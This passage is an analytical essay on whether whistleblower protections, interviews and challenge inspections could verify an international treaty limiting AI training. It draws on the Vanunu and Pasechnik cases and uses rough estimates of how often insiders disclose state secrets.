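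The other problem is that a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. This appears to let either country block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Copying that rule would make an insider's report considerably more useful.

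The low threshold also reduces the number of potential witnesses. At the speed the European Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10^24 operations take about 560,000 chip-hours. The draft treaty allows groups of up to 16 such chips to operate outside monitored facilities, as long as nobody combines them for prohibited training. Four of these groups could together reach the limit in a year, using chips that cost about $2 million in total. A handful of engineers might be enough, compared with the 290 participants estimated for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Detection would have to rely more on monitoring chip sales.

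### Easy to build, perhaps hard to use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys dozens of ways to check compliance, including a whistleblower programme that would guarantee asylum and provide reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance. International inspectors would also interview AI staff in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. The draft treaty is weaker here because it lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, and she would be unwise to reveal her government's secret in front of one of its officials.

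Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of both whistleblower programmes and interviews as "High" and think either could be ready in less than a year. They rate secure devices that attach to AI chips and monitor their use as "Medium" and expect them to take two to five years.

But a "High" rating means only that there is no major technological obstacle. The ratings assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. The ratings are good evidence that a treaty could include interviews from the start, but not that a state would let its staff speak freely or that the staff would dare to.

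### Mordechai Vanunu

Israel began building a nuclear reactor near Dimona in 1958 and had it running by about 1964. The reactor was public knowledge, but Israel said it was for research. American scientists visited several times in the 1960s and found no proof of a weapons programme. According to later accounts, their hosts had built false walls to hide the lifts to an underground plant that separated plutonium for bombs.

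Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Dimona for about nine years. He secretly took around 60 photographs, lost his job in 1985 and left the country. In September 1986 he told his story to the *Sunday Times* in London. Experts who examined his evidence concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought.

The newspaper spent several weeks checking his account. Before it published, an agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, befriended him and persuaded him to fly to Rome with her. Other agents drugged him there and took him to Israel. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent nearly 12 of those years in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the authorities barred him from leaving Israel and from speaking to foreigners without permission.

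Vanunu said that about 150 of Dimona's 2,700 staff could enter the underground plant. If that number was fairly constant over 20 years, the plant's secret lasted for

150 × 20 = 3,000 person-years

before one insider made it public. That suggests a yearly chance of about 0.03% per person, well below the 0.2–1% estimated from company cases. At that rate, the chance that any of twelve people would speak in a given year is only 0.4%. The estimate is very rough, and other insiders may have told foreign governments without the public ever hearing of it. But it makes sense that people speak less often when they risk prison instead of their careers.

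Dimona resembles a hidden run in a known data centre, because outsiders knew the building existed but not what was happening inside. The main difference is that Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret Vanunu exposed was not a breach of it.

### Would the proposals have helped him?

If Israel had accepted a treaty with all these protections, private visits might have worked better than the American tours did. A technician who compared the declared floor plan with the building he worked in would have noticed that the plan omitted the underground floors. But the inspectors would have had to invite technicians as well as scientists, and Israel could have chosen to send only people who worked above ground.

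Article X covers information given to the treaty's members, so it would not have protected Vanunu for going to a newspaper. If he had gone to the British government, he could have claimed asylum, but asylum alone wouldn't have stopped him from boarding a flight to Rome. He also needed somebody to warn him about strangers and, probably, a guarded place to live. That help would have had to start when he first made contact, because his abductors acted while the newspaper was still checking his story.

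Asylum can protect a witness, at least one who is already abroad and whose evidence a foreign government wants. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet biologist who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 during a trip to France. He revealed that the Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons programme, which had violated a treaty for well over a decade. Britain protected him, and he lived there until his death in 2001. His information helped Britain and the United States press for visits to the laboratories.

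Someone who is still in their own country is harder to protect. The 1951 Refugee Convention covers only people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution, and a government can argue that it is merely prosecuting a spy. Scher and colleagues think the convention may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to cover AI whistleblowers. They also cite a 1949 law that lets the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year together with their immediate families.

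Relatives are probably the hardest people to protect. If an engineer, her husband and their children all try to leave the country in the same week, the state may guess why before they reach the airport. Her parents and brother may not want to leave. Article X forbids the government to punish them, but it relies on the same government that threatens them to obey. Other members could impose sanctions or demand that the government give up chips, though this would also draw attention to the engineer. For many people with families, reporting anonymously during a routine visit would be safer than seeking asylum.

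However, anonymity makes it easier for a rival state to plant a false report. It could bribe an employee to claim that three lawful projects were really one training run, or send a defector with forged planning documents. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only for allegations that inspectors could confirm independently. That would deter people who lie for the reward, but not a spy paid by her own government.

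A false report can do damage even if nobody fully believes it. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then investigating the suspicious site more closely. If that fails, inspectors might examine the code directly or, in extreme cases, demand that the state turn off its chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a 30-day pause for 20,000 chips would cost about

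20,000 × 720 × $2 ≈ $29 million

and the rival might also learn something from the code. The draft treaty limits the potential for harassment by allowing no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

A guilty government can exploit the same doubts by calling a true report a fabrication. While the *Sunday Times* was checking Vanunu's account, another British newspaper suggested that he was a hoaxer. His photographs helped because physicists could examine them without trusting him. Scher and colleagues leave payments out of Article X, noting that governments may see them as bribing citizens to defect.

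Inspectors could test an accusation of a split run by asking everyone on the three projects the same questions during their next routine visits. A rival would struggle to recruit dozens of engineers to support a lie. The accused government has more power over those engineers, so their denials would be weaker evidence than confirmation from several who could not have agreed on a story beforehand.
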